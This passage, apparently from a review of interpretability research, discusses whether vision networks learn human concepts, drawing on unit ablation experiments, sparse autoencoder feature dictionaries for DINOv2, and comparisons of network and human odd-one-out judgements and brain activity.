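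Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same for overall accuracy but a different result for single classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that classifies places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Because the network has 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

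Freiesleben remains unconvinced. He puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, apart from an extreme case of 50%, and expects that ResNet would probably recognise airplanes almost as well with all 37 airplane units removed. He gives no experimental result for that prediction, but Bau and colleagues ran a similar test on their scene classifier in 2020. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when they removed units in groups.

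| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. This is stronger evidence than Freiesleben allows, because it shows that a small group of units can be essential to one class and nearly irrelevant to the rest. But Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect on the class, regardless of which word they matched. The experiment also tests whether the network can still recognise a ski resort, which is only indirect evidence that it can or can't recognise snow.

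Bau and colleagues ran a more direct test on a network that had learned from unlabeled photographs to generate outdoor scenes with churches. Turning off 20 units that matched "tree" removed more than half of the tree area in its pictures. The network left other objects intact and filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added a door to a wall, but not to a tree or the sky. Freiesleben, who doubts much of the evidence from classifiers, calls this kind of work on image-generating networks a strong step in the right direction. Still, it took 20 units to remove that much of the tree area, so the network has no single tree unit.

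Removal also can't show that a network had to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point, and notes that removing a selective unit sometimes hurts performance on a different class from the one it was selective for. Freiesleben reports a different experiment by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. Networks discouraged from forming selective units sometimes performed better, and networks pushed towards selectivity performed worse. A trained network may depend on its snow unit even though another network could do the same job without one.

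### Whose vocabulary decides

Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn both human concepts and concepts people don't use, but that they don't represent human concepts in single units. He contrasts this with the view of Olah and colleagues, who studied many units closely and argued in 2020 that individual units do store separate concepts. On their account, the connections between units work like reasoning with those concepts, and all networks that perform certain tasks must develop the same concepts. Some of their best examples come from early layers, where units that detect edges feed into units that detect curves.

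The removal experiments suggest that Freiesleben goes slightly too far. Some units respond to beds or snow and matter for the scenes where these are important, so they come close to meeting both of his conditions for representing a concept. But he is right that units and words don't match one to one. A word often corresponds to many units, a unit often responds to several things, and the San Francisco example suggests that some concepts have no unit of their own.

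"Polysemantic" may be a judgement about our vocabulary rather than about the network. Someone who had never heard of Spider-Man would call a CLIP unit polysemantic if it responded to both spiders and Spider-Man. An English speaker would say the same of a unit for the French word *mouton*, which means both sheep and mutton. The unit for "white ellipsoids and jets" might likewise respond to one property, such as being pale, smooth and elongated, for which English has no common word. Network dissection and CLIP-Dissect could not identify such a concept, because they can only label units with words that people have given them.

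This objection is plausible for some units, but any two things have something in common, so one can always claim that a unit follows a concept that people lack. Under the working definition of a concept, the unit must also sort new cases, and the network must use the sorting. For the white ellipsoids, researchers could show the network other pale, smooth, elongated things, such as airships, eggs and bars of soap, along with dark jets and white cubes. If the unit responds to the pale, smooth, elongated things but not to the jets and cubes, it probably detects a single property.

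Researchers could then check how later layers use the unit's activation. In the layer with cats, cars and bees, the first unit responds identically to cars and bees, but the next layer uses the second unit to tell them apart. "Car or bee" is therefore not a concept of that network, which never treats cars and bees as one kind of thing. If later layers treat white ellipsoids and jets alike, the network has a category that English lacks, but if they distinguish the two, the unit that responds to both can fairly be called "polysemantic".

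## Feature dictionaries and the words attached to them

If a layer stores its features as directions across many units, as superposition suggests, researchers have to find those directions before they can ask what each one represents. They usually do this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vision network's representations while keeping the network's own weights fixed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

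The autoencoder takes a representation x and computes a much longer list z of coefficients, one for each feature in a dictionary. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the plainest version:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The loss is

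L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the original representation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest coefficients.

In the layer with two units and three directions, the directions were (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for bees, so a picture with a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87). Coefficients of 1 for cat, 1 for car and 0 for bee rebuild this exactly, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, so the set that matches the picture's contents has the lower loss. The lowest possible loss is 0.19, with coefficients of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, because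 shrinking the coefficients slightly lowers the penalty by a little more than it raises the rebuilding error.

But if cats and cars nearly always appear together, a dictionary with room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), can rebuild the picture with a single coefficient, and the loss falls to about 0.10. The autoencoder lowers its loss by merging cats and cars, even though the vision network may keep them apart in its later layers. The dictionary therefore depends on which things occur together in the images as well as on the vision network.

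Training a feature dictionary produces numbered directions without using words, and researchers can look up the pictures that activate each one. A person or another model then gives the direction a name, such as "rabbit ear". They may misname a feature that the vision network uses, or give a convincing name to one it never uses.

### What a dictionary for DINOv2 contains

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels. The version of DINOv2 they used divides a picture into 256 patches and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each, plus five vectors that belong to no patch. To build the dictionary, they trained an autoencoder on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures and allowed it only eight active features per vector. It still captured more than 88% of the variation in the original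 vectors.

To find which features matter for a task, the researchers trained simple readouts, which compute an answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in DINOv2's vectors. They measured a feature's importance by multiplying its average coefficient by the weight the readout gives to its direction. Classification used a wide range of features. For segmentation, the task of marking which patches belong to which object, the 50 most important features all responded to outlines and borders. To study depth, the researchers removed one kind of clue at a time from pictures and recorded which features changed. Most of the features important for judging depth fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and sudden changes in fine detail. DINOv2's training had not included outlines or distances.

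For each of several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features for classification was active over much of the picture but not on the animal. It stopped being active when the researchers masked the animal, so it was not simply detecting background. In the case of rabbits, it responds, roughly, to patches that are not part of a rabbit in pictures that contain one. A patch of grass can carry this information because DINOv2's layers pass information between patches. English has no word for such a feature, so the researchers called it "Elsewhere". Someone who saw only a map of where it is active might wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass, like the network that may recognise wolves by the snow.

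The "Elsewhere" features nearly meet the working definition of a concept, since they separate patches into two groups and the readout uses the separation. But the researchers found these features through a readout trained on ImageNet's labels, so human categories determined which of the 32,000 features looked important. The features themselves came from a network and an autoencoder trained without labels.

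Hundreds of other features were active only in the vectors that do not belong to any patch. They responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or the distortion of a wide-angle lens. Photographers have words for these properties, but people do not usually label them in a photograph. Three more features were active throughout the collection and marked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

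### Directions or regions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a representation is a sum of a few features whose directions are nearly independent. Fel and colleagues found that their dictionary fitted this assumption only partly. Features that served the same task tended to have similar directions. Some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, as if they were two ends of one scale.

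They propose instead that a patch's vector is a sum of several mixtures, each from its own set of prototypes. A patch of rabbit fur might be

(0.9 rabbit + 0.1 fox) + (0.7 brown + 0.3 white) + (0.8 fluffy + 0.2 smooth).

Within each set, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. This resembles attention in DINOv2. An attention head gives each patch a weighted average of vectors from the whole picture, using softmax weights that add up to 1, and the layer then adds the results from several heads. The match is incomplete because the network also has layers of ordinary units between the attention steps, and these need not preserve sums of mixtures.

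On this account, a concept is a region around one or more prototypes. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who holds that if two points fall under a concept, so does every point on the straight line between them. A vector can become more rabbit-like only until it reaches the rabbit prototype, whereas if the concept were a direction, the vector could always become more rabbit-like by moving further along it. The separate sets would also give the network some conceptual structure, because they determine which concepts compete (rabbit and fox) and which combine (rabbit and brown).

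Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and some of it is hard to interpret. They count it in favour of the proposal that a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the area where real vectors lie. But adding together regions of the kind Gärdenfors describes gives another such region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result therefore fits the proposal only if different patches draw on different sets of prototypes, or if real vectors fill only part of the region. In another test, ten prototypes per picture were enough to rebuild its patches as accurately as the autoencoder did. The prototypes had an easier task, though, because each set of ten had to fit only one picture, while the autoencoder's dictionary had to serve the whole collection.

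Even if the proposal is right, you can't tell from the vectors of one layer which prototypes produced them. Suppose the vectors fill a regular hexagon. You can make this hexagon by adding every point of a triangle to every point of the same triangle turned upside down, or by adding three line segments in the same way. The network could therefore have two sets of three prototypes or three sets of two. Fel and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers to settle it.

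### Is the dictionary the network's own?

An autoencoder always produces a dictionary, so having one doesn't show that the vision network uses those features. One check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random start to see whether the same features appear. Fel and colleagues note that separate runs of ordinary sparse autoencoders give inconsistent features. If "rabbit ear" appears in one dictionary but not the next, it is hard to regard as part of the vision network. The researchers therefore require every direction in their own autoencoder's dictionary to be a weighted average of real representations, which they approximate with 128,000 typical vectors. They report that this rule makes dictionaries reproducible.

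Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient, because a strict enough rule for choosing the dictionary can produce it whatever the network does. If the rule were to use the first 32,000 vectors in the file, every run would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about concepts.

A second problem is that the loss treats each patch separately, so shuffling a picture's patches without changing their vectors leaves the total the same. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches are unrelated. In real pictures, grass and ceilings cover many neighbouring patches. The researchers confirmed that a patch's neighbours predict its DINOv2 vector better than randomly chosen patches from the same picture do. Since using one feature for a whole lawn does not in itself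 lower the loss, an autoencoder may divide the lawn among several features, each with holes where another is active. Someone who counted these fragments would conclude that the network has several concepts for grass.

Their solution splits each patch's coefficients into two parts. The loss penalises one part for differing from the neighbours' coefficients, while the other part is for local details such as edges and small objects. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, this version recovered the concepts better than the standard one in about 96% of comparisons. On DINOv2, the researchers used human-drawn object outlines to find the feature that best detected each class, then compared its accuracy with that of a readout trained directly on the labels. With one common type of autoencoder, the best features reached 57.5% of the readout's score in the standard version and 65.4% in the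 split version.

The standard autoencoder made a more faithful copy, capturing more of the variation between patches by 0.11 for broad patterns and 0.37 for fine ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mencattini and colleagues accept a less faithful copy because they want features that people can understand, and they argue that concepts mostly extend over broad areas. But the borders that matter for segmentation are fine patterns. The outlines in the test also came from people, so a better score shows that the features fit human categories more closely, not that DINOv2 itself treats a lawn as one thing.

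### How well the features can be described and predicted

If a description of a feature is right, it should predict where the feature will be active in new pictures. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had a model write a caption for every square. A language model then received the captions for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, along with the activation in each square, and proposed a description. It used that description to predict the activations in ten other pictures, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description was no help.

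The researchers tested three kinds of autoencoder on three vision networks and three collections of images. The table shows the scores for each kind, averaged over the nine combinations of network and image collection.

| Autoencoder | Features active | Variation captured | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on coefficients | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| Keeps only the largest coefficients | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
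| Picks features one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

All three kinds copied the representations well, but even the best combination scored only 0.43 on prediction. So a dictionary can be accurate but hard to put into words. However, the first two kinds were hardly sparse, with 20% to 50% of their features active. Fel and colleagues allowed only eight of 32,000 features (0.025%) to be active, so dictionaries like theirs may not score as low.

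It is also unclear how well the score measures what people would understand. A second measure, designed to check whether a feature stands for a single thing, did not correlate with the score. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people on two features, one for branches and one for water. The correlation was 0.62 across 14 usable pictures, but with so few pictures the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

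The researchers acknowledge that captions lose information and that the captions or the language model may cause a low score. An "Elsewhere" feature would probably score low because the squares where it is active might show grass, a fence and some sky, and their captions would have nothing in common. A low score can therefore mean either that a feature is a meaningless mixture or that it follows a consistent rule that captions of small squares can't express.

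### Comparison with random directions

With hundreds of thousands of features, some will match a human category by luck. Olson and colleagues measured how many by comparing autoencoder features with random vectors. They recorded which ImageNet classes activated each feature and found the smallest WordNet group that contained all of them. The feature's coverage is

number of classes that activate the feature / number of ImageNet classes in that group.

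Suppose ImageNet has a group of five shark and ray classes. A feature that responds to all five and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also responds to submarines, the smallest group that contains all six classes includes most of ImageNet, and its coverage drops to nearly zero.

Across 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 autoencoder features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. None of the 61,440 original units did, though about 60 would have at the autoencoder's rate. In one late layer, 90 features each perfectly fitted a group of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Neither DINOv2 nor the autoencoder was trained with labels.

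The features clearly beat chance, but the comparison may overstate their advantage. Training pushes autoencoder features to be zero for most pictures, while a random direction usually responds a little to many things, which would lower its coverage. A feature that responds to only one class also automatically has a coverage of 1. A harder test would train the same autoencoder on a vision network with random weights, which would show how much of the result depends on what DINOv2 learned.

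The 479 features are also only about 0.1% of the total, so WordNet's groups of English nouns describe very little of the dictionary. The other features can still be meaningful. A feature for outlines or shadows, for example, responds to objects of many classes and will never match a WordNet group.

### Features that respond to a picture and its word

In a vision-language model, image patches and pieces of text pass through the same layers, so one dictionary can cover both. Researchers can then count the features that respond to both a thing and its name, as CLIP's spider unit does.

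Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, compared what features respond to in pictures and in text, using four layers of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion weights. For each feature, they collected the parts of pictures and the words in captions that activated it most. Other models summarised what the picture parts had in common and what the words had in common, then judged whether the two summaries matched. Of the standard features that had a recognisable meaning, 66% to 77% responded to both pictures and text, depending on the layer, but the two meanings matched for only 29% to 33% of these. Multiplying the two rates for each layer shows that 20% to 25% of recognisable features responded to the same thing in both forms.

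The researchers also built a modified autoencoder that encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of a picture. This raised the share of matching meanings to between 32% and 37%. Some of its features, such as one for dogs with their tongues out, responded to pictures and descriptions of the same thing. Another responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire" in text. A count of features that respond to both pictures and text would include this one, even though it doesn't link a word to the thing that word names.

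Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found far fewer shared features in LLaVA-NeXT, another open model. They classed 2,291 of the first 5,000 features in its dictionary as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as both. To count as both, a feature needed one description based on pictures and one based on text, with a similarity of at least 0.8 as measured with two other models, CLIP and ALIGN. Only 249 features had both descriptions. A threshold of 0.7 would have raised the count to 223, and one of 0.9 would have cut it to 23.

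The two studies used different models and dictionaries, which could explain some of the gap between 132 in 5,000 and one in four. But the effect of the threshold suggests that much of the gap comes from how strictly the researchers defined a match. By either count, most features are not shared between a picture and its word. Both models trained on images together with text, so the shared features can't show whether the visual grouping formed before the network linked it to a word.

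### Names from models that learned from captions

Nobody can inspect 32,000 features by hand with much care, so researchers often leave the naming to a model. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, describe a common rule, which they then refine, for features found in a network based on CLIP. The name of feature k is

arg max over v of cos(d_k, T(v)),

where d_k is the feature's direction, v is a word from a fixed vocabulary and T(v) is the vector that CLIP's text network gives to that word. The feature gets whichever word points most nearly in the same direction.

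Naming features this way conveniently makes them readable, but using the names as evidence that vision networks arrive at human concepts by themselves would be circular. CLIP's training moved images towards their captions. If a direction in its image representations lies close to the vector for "sailboat", one reason is that people wrote "sailboat" under pictures of sailboats. Training the autoencoder without labels doesn't remove this influence, because the captions had already shaped the representations it takes apart.

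There is less circularity with DINOv2, because it learned its representations without captions. But DINOv2 has no vectors for words, so an automatic name has to come from a model that learned from captions, which will tend to describe pictures the way captions do. A rule that always picks the nearest word would give even an "Elsewhere" feature an ordinary name, perhaps "rabbit" or "grass".

Using other models to check the names one model proposes is only a partly independent test, because the models may share the same associations. Lanza and colleagues used a large version of LLaVA to generate each description and CLIP and ALIGN to score it. All three were trained on pictures paired with text. If a feature responds to dog collars, LLaVA might label it "dog" and CLIP might give that label a high score, because collars in photographs are usually on dogs.

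The researchers also gave LLaVA the question and answer that accompanied each picture in the dataset. CLIP ranked the resulting description first for the pictures it was based on in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for an earlier method that did not use this text. The extra text may have helped LLaVA identify what the visible patches showed, but it may also have supplied words for parts of the picture that the feature did not respond to.

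A better check is the kind of test described for the unit that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. For the supposed dog feature, researchers could use pictures of a dog without a collar, a cat with one, and a collar lying on a table. They would only need to know what is in each picture and measure the activation, without a caption-trained model to judge the match. Fel and colleagues did something similar. They masked the rabbit and found that activity elsewhere in the picture disappeared, so they learned what the feature depended on even though no existing vocabulary had a word for it.

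## How networks group objects, compared with people

The names in a feature dictionary often come from a model that learned from captions, which makes it hard to tell whose categories the features follow. Psychologists can compare groupings without names by showing a person three objects and asking which is least like the other two. A program can run the same test on a network by comparing the vectors the network produces for pictures of the three objects.

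### Choosing the odd one out

The largest set of these judgements uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, including animals, foods and tools. The set contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible groups of three, so people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

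Nobody tells the participants what kind of likeness counts. Suppose a learner describes each object with two numbers, one for being green and round and one for being a fruit. A lime is (1, 1), a tennis ball is (1, 0) and a banana is (0, 1). The learner computes the similarity of two objects x and y as

s = w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two dimensions. The most similar pair belongs together, and the third object is the odd one out.

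| Weights (green and round; fruit) | Lime and ball | Lime and banana | Ball and banana | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1; 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ball or banana |
| 2; 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | banana |
| 1; 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | ball |

With equal weights, the lime goes equally well with the banana or the ball. Doubling the first weight makes the banana the odd one out, and doubling the second makes it the ball. Learners with any of these weights can tell which things are fruit and which are green and round, so by the working definition they have the same concepts. Their conceptual structure differs because the weights change which object is most similar to the lime.

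People often disagree about a triplet, so researchers use softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. In the second row of the table, the banana is the most likely choice, with a probability of 0.67.

### The dimensions behind the choices

Given enough choices, a program can also work backwards and search for the dimensions that best predict them. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this for people and for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. To get each choice from the network, they showed it three pictures and recorded the activations of the 4,096 units in the layer before the class scores. They then multiplied each pair of activation vectors entry by entry and added up the products. The pair with the highest total counted as the most similar, and the third picture was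 the odd one out. They collected 20 million such choices over 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects.

The program started with 150 random numbers for each object, one per dimension, and adjusted them to predict the choices. It allowed no negative numbers, so one dimension couldn't cancel another, and it favoured zeros, since a typical object has only a few notable properties. It also discarded dimensions that clearly mattered for only a handful of objects. This left 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, which captured 84% and 83% of the variation in similarity between pictures, respectively.

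The near match between 70 and 68 dimensions means very little, because the number depends on the data and the rule for discarding dimensions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used 45 dimensions for human judgements, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66. What the dimensions respond to is more informative than their number.

Mahner and colleagues showed two raters the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without saying whether the dimension came from people or a network. The raters called a dimension semantic if it described what kind of thing an object was, such as food or technology, and visual if it described appearance, such as being round, green or stringy. They rated most of the dimensions from people as semantic, and most of the network's as visual or a mixture, such as "green and organic".

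Four more networks, including CLIP, showed the same lean towards appearance, although it was weaker there. In VGG-16 it was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the layer just before the scores. A network trained to give semantic answers can therefore still arrange objects largely by how they look.

The line between visual and semantic dimensions is blurred, and the two raters agreed on only 82% of their ratings before a third person settled the rest. As a check, the researchers tried to predict each dimension from a text model's vectors for the objects' names. Text should predict semantic dimensions, such as whether an object is a food, better than visual ones, such as whether it is round. The accuracy of the predictions separated the two kinds well, so the ratings probably reflect more than the raters' personal judgment.

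Some of the dimensions people use to group objects are also hard to name with a single term. The 66 listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* include "wood-related or brown", "paper-related or flat" and "tools or elongated". Each mixes what a thing is with how it looks, much as VGG-16's mixed dimensions do. Having to use two English words for a network's dimension doesn't alone make it foreign to human thought.

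### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.55 between VGG-16's similarities between objects and people's. To find out where the agreement came from, they paired each human dimension with the network dimension most like it. A few pairs reached a correlation of 0.80, and the correlations for the rest declined gradually. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall match, so the match didn't depend on just a few obvious categories such as animals and food.

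Even the best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions had important differences. Both people and the network had a dimension that looked animal-related. Animals consistently scored high on the human dimension, but some scored very low on the network's, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. The network's string-related dimension also included things that weren't string, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

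Three common ways of inspecting a network had not revealed this. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture drove a dimension, generated new pictures that scored as high as possible on it, and changed one property at a time, for instance by turning a white toilet black. The results mostly fitted the names people had given the dimensions. But the first two methods show what produces a high score, and many animals can score high on an animal-related dimension while others do not. Oikarinen and Weng found the same problem with single units: the names described the units' strongest responses much better than their moderate ones.

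Despite these differences, a person and a network can make the same choice. Asked to pick the odd one out of a lime, a lemon and a hammer, a person might pick the hammer because the others are fruit, while a network might pick it because the others are small, round and brightly coloured. If a banana replaced the lemon, their choices could differ.

Mahner and colleagues deleted one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. Across 10 million triplets of objects, semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16's. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network chose the same object but based the choice on different dimensions. A high rate of agreement can therefore overstate how similarly they group objects, just as correct labels can.

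### Similar dimensions in models that read

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Du and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of analysis to models trained on language. They compared people's choices on the THINGS objects with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), 66 dimensions described each set of choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and they closely matched people's dimensions. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that models that take images as well as text agreed better with people's choices.

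These models were trained very differently from VGG-16, so the results may not contradict the findings on that network. ChatGPT-3.5 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which limes appear with lemons in recipes and tennis balls appear with rackets. If it treats limes and lemons as alike, it may have learned this from how people write about them. "Emerge naturally" in the title therefore means only that nobody trained the models on the odd-one-out task. Human categories were present throughout their training text, so the models did not arrive at the dimensions independently of them. The study is good evidence that language carries much of the structure behind people's judgements, including some visual properties, but it gives little reason to think that a network would find the same structure in images alone.

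Both models are also several generations old, so the figures don't show how closely current models agree with people.

### Training on human judgements

If networks and people weight similar properties differently, training networks on human judgements might bring the two closer. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, starts from a difference in how they organise knowledge. People organise what they know in levels, from fine distinctions to coarse ones. For example, they see a dalmatian as close to a terrier, less close to a trout, and least close to a teapot. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*, networks generally don't capture all of these levels and have difficulty with things that are related but look different. This fits Malashin and colleagues'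 finding that distances between classes in ImageNet classifiers correlated with WordNet's to some extent but never closely.

In AligNet, the researchers first use the THINGS judgements to learn a linear transformation of the vectors of a trained network, the teacher. The transformed teacher then picks the odd one out in a very large number of triplets of ImageNet pictures. Finally, the researchers train another network, the student, on the teacher's similarities. They use a teacher because 4.7 million human choices over 1,854 objects are not much data for retraining a large network. As a result, most of the choices the student learns from are a model's predictions of what people would choose.

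A linear transformation multiplies a vector z by a matrix W, so the similarity of two pictures becomes

(Wz_i)·(Wz_j).

In the example with the lime, a matrix that multiplies the first number by √2 and leaves the second alone doubles the weight of "green and round", since the factor applies to both pictures being compared. A matrix can also multiply a dimension by zero, so that only part of the space, a subspace, affects the similarities. It can't create a distinction between two pictures with identical vectors, because their vectors are still identical afterwards.

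If a linear transformation is enough to make a network's choices match people's, then the distinctions people use were already in its vectors but weighted differently. In this report's terms, the network had something close to the human concepts but a different conceptual structure. To support this conclusion, the match must also hold for objects that the researchers left out when they fitted the matrix. Otherwise it may reflect overfitting, because a matrix for a layer with 4,096 units can contain nearly 17 million numbers, enough to fit chance patterns in people's judgements.

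The Max Planck Institute describes the outcome as a visual understanding closer to that of people. Mahner and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which training on human similarity judgments made networks more robust and better at tasks unlike those they were trained on, so human groupings seem to be useful to networks. But after such training, a network agrees with people partly because it learned from their answers, just as a classifier gives correct labels partly because it was trained on them. The network's state before the transformation is therefore better evidence of what networks form by themselves.

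### What language adds

CLIP's weaker bias towards appearance suggests that training with captions makes a network's groupings more like people's. Earlier comparisons also support this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* measured how often many networks picked the same odd one out of three objects as people did, with separate results for triplets that depended on different human dimensions. Image-text models were among the best for almost every dimension. They made almost no errors on triplets where people's answers should be very consistent, while ImageNet classifiers made a substantial number.

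In that study, ViT-G/14, a large classifier trained on a huge labelled collection called JFT, did about as well as the image-text models. It was trained without captions, so the amount and variety of training pictures, rather than language, may explain much of the difference. CLIP was also trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains.

ImageNet classifiers did clearly worst on an animal-related dimension, even though their classes include many dog breeds. One-hot labels may help explain this, since they give no reward for treating different breeds alike as animals.

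Monkeys see well but have no language, so they can serve as a comparison. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which monkeys learned to sort pictures by rules they had to work out for themselves. If a flamingo belongs in one group and a tuna in the other, the rule might be "bird or fish", but it could also be "flies or swims". A learner following the first rule would put a penguin with the flamingo, while one following the second would put it with the tuna. This is Wittgenstein's problem with the two nuts, and Wang gives a similar answer, that how the learner treats new cases shows which rule it learned.

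Three rhesus monkeys used a touchscreen to drag pictures into one of two boxes, and got juice for correct choices. Within days, they learned to separate animate from inanimate things, natural from artificial ones, and mammals from other animals. They sorted new THINGS photographs, each shown once, correctly 75% to 93% of the time, and did about as well on kinds of object they hadn't seen in training as on those they had. When the experimenters assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures, so in the original tasks they weren't just memorising which box each kind of object belonged in.

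These networks did poorly on two rules. They scored between 46% and 64% when sorting things related to fire, such as lighters, from things related to water, such as taps, where guessing gives 50%. They did no better than chance when sorting objects from Western culture, such as Easter eggs, from objects from Eastern culture, such as mooncakes. People were almost perfect at both. Networks trained without captions scored 53% to 75% on fire and water and 46% to 60% on the cultures, while CLIP was above chance on both.

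The experimenters scored the people, monkeys and networks on each test picture and measured the distance between their lists of scores. The monkeys' scores were closest to those of networks trained without captions, such as AlexNet, a 2012 ImageNet classifier. People's scores were closest to those of CLIP and SigLIP2, two similar image-text models.

The distance depends on how many pictures a learner gets right as well as on which ones. People got nearly everything right, so any network with high scores, such as CLIP, would be fairly close to them. The experimenters found similar results with a correlation, which ignores overall accuracy, but people made so few errors that the correlation is not very informative. AlexNet also learned from human categories, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels.

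The two hard rules may also test knowledge rather than language. A fire extinguisher doesn't look like a lighter, but both have to do with fire. People know this partly from using them or watching others use them. CLIP could have learned it from captions that mention fire, but a monkey in a laboratory has no obvious way to learn it. A monkey raised around lighters and extinguishers might do better, even if it learned no words.

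The rules that the monkeys did learn are more surprising, because "mammal" and "artificial" seem like categories that someone would have to explain. The monkeys could sort new cases by sight alone. However, the experimenters chose the rules and rewarded the monkeys for following them. The experiment shows that the monkeys' vision can support a division between mammals and other animals, but not whether they would make that division unprompted. The same caution applies to a readout trained on DINOv2's vectors.

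### Comparisons with the brain

Some researchers compare networks with brain activity instead of behaviour. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person or animal, and test how well a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the response of a neuron or a brain region. They can also compare which pairs of pictures produce similar patterns in the network and in the brain.

The dimensions that Du and colleagues extracted from language models correlated with activity in brain regions that respond strongly to particular categories, including the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. Mahner and colleagues cite studies in which CLIP predicted activity in the human visual cortex better than other networks did. In one of those studies, the researchers attribute this to both language and a large, diverse set of pictures, so the study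 doesn't separate their effects any better than the behavioural comparisons do.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compared brain activity in people looking at scenes with vision models given the pictures and language models given only captions. The layers of the vision models roughly followed the order of the brain's visual areas, with early layers matching areas near the back of the head and later layers matching areas further forward. The language models didn't follow this order, which is reasonable because captions replace edges and colours with words. If a language model matches some brain region, the match must come from the caption's description of the scene.

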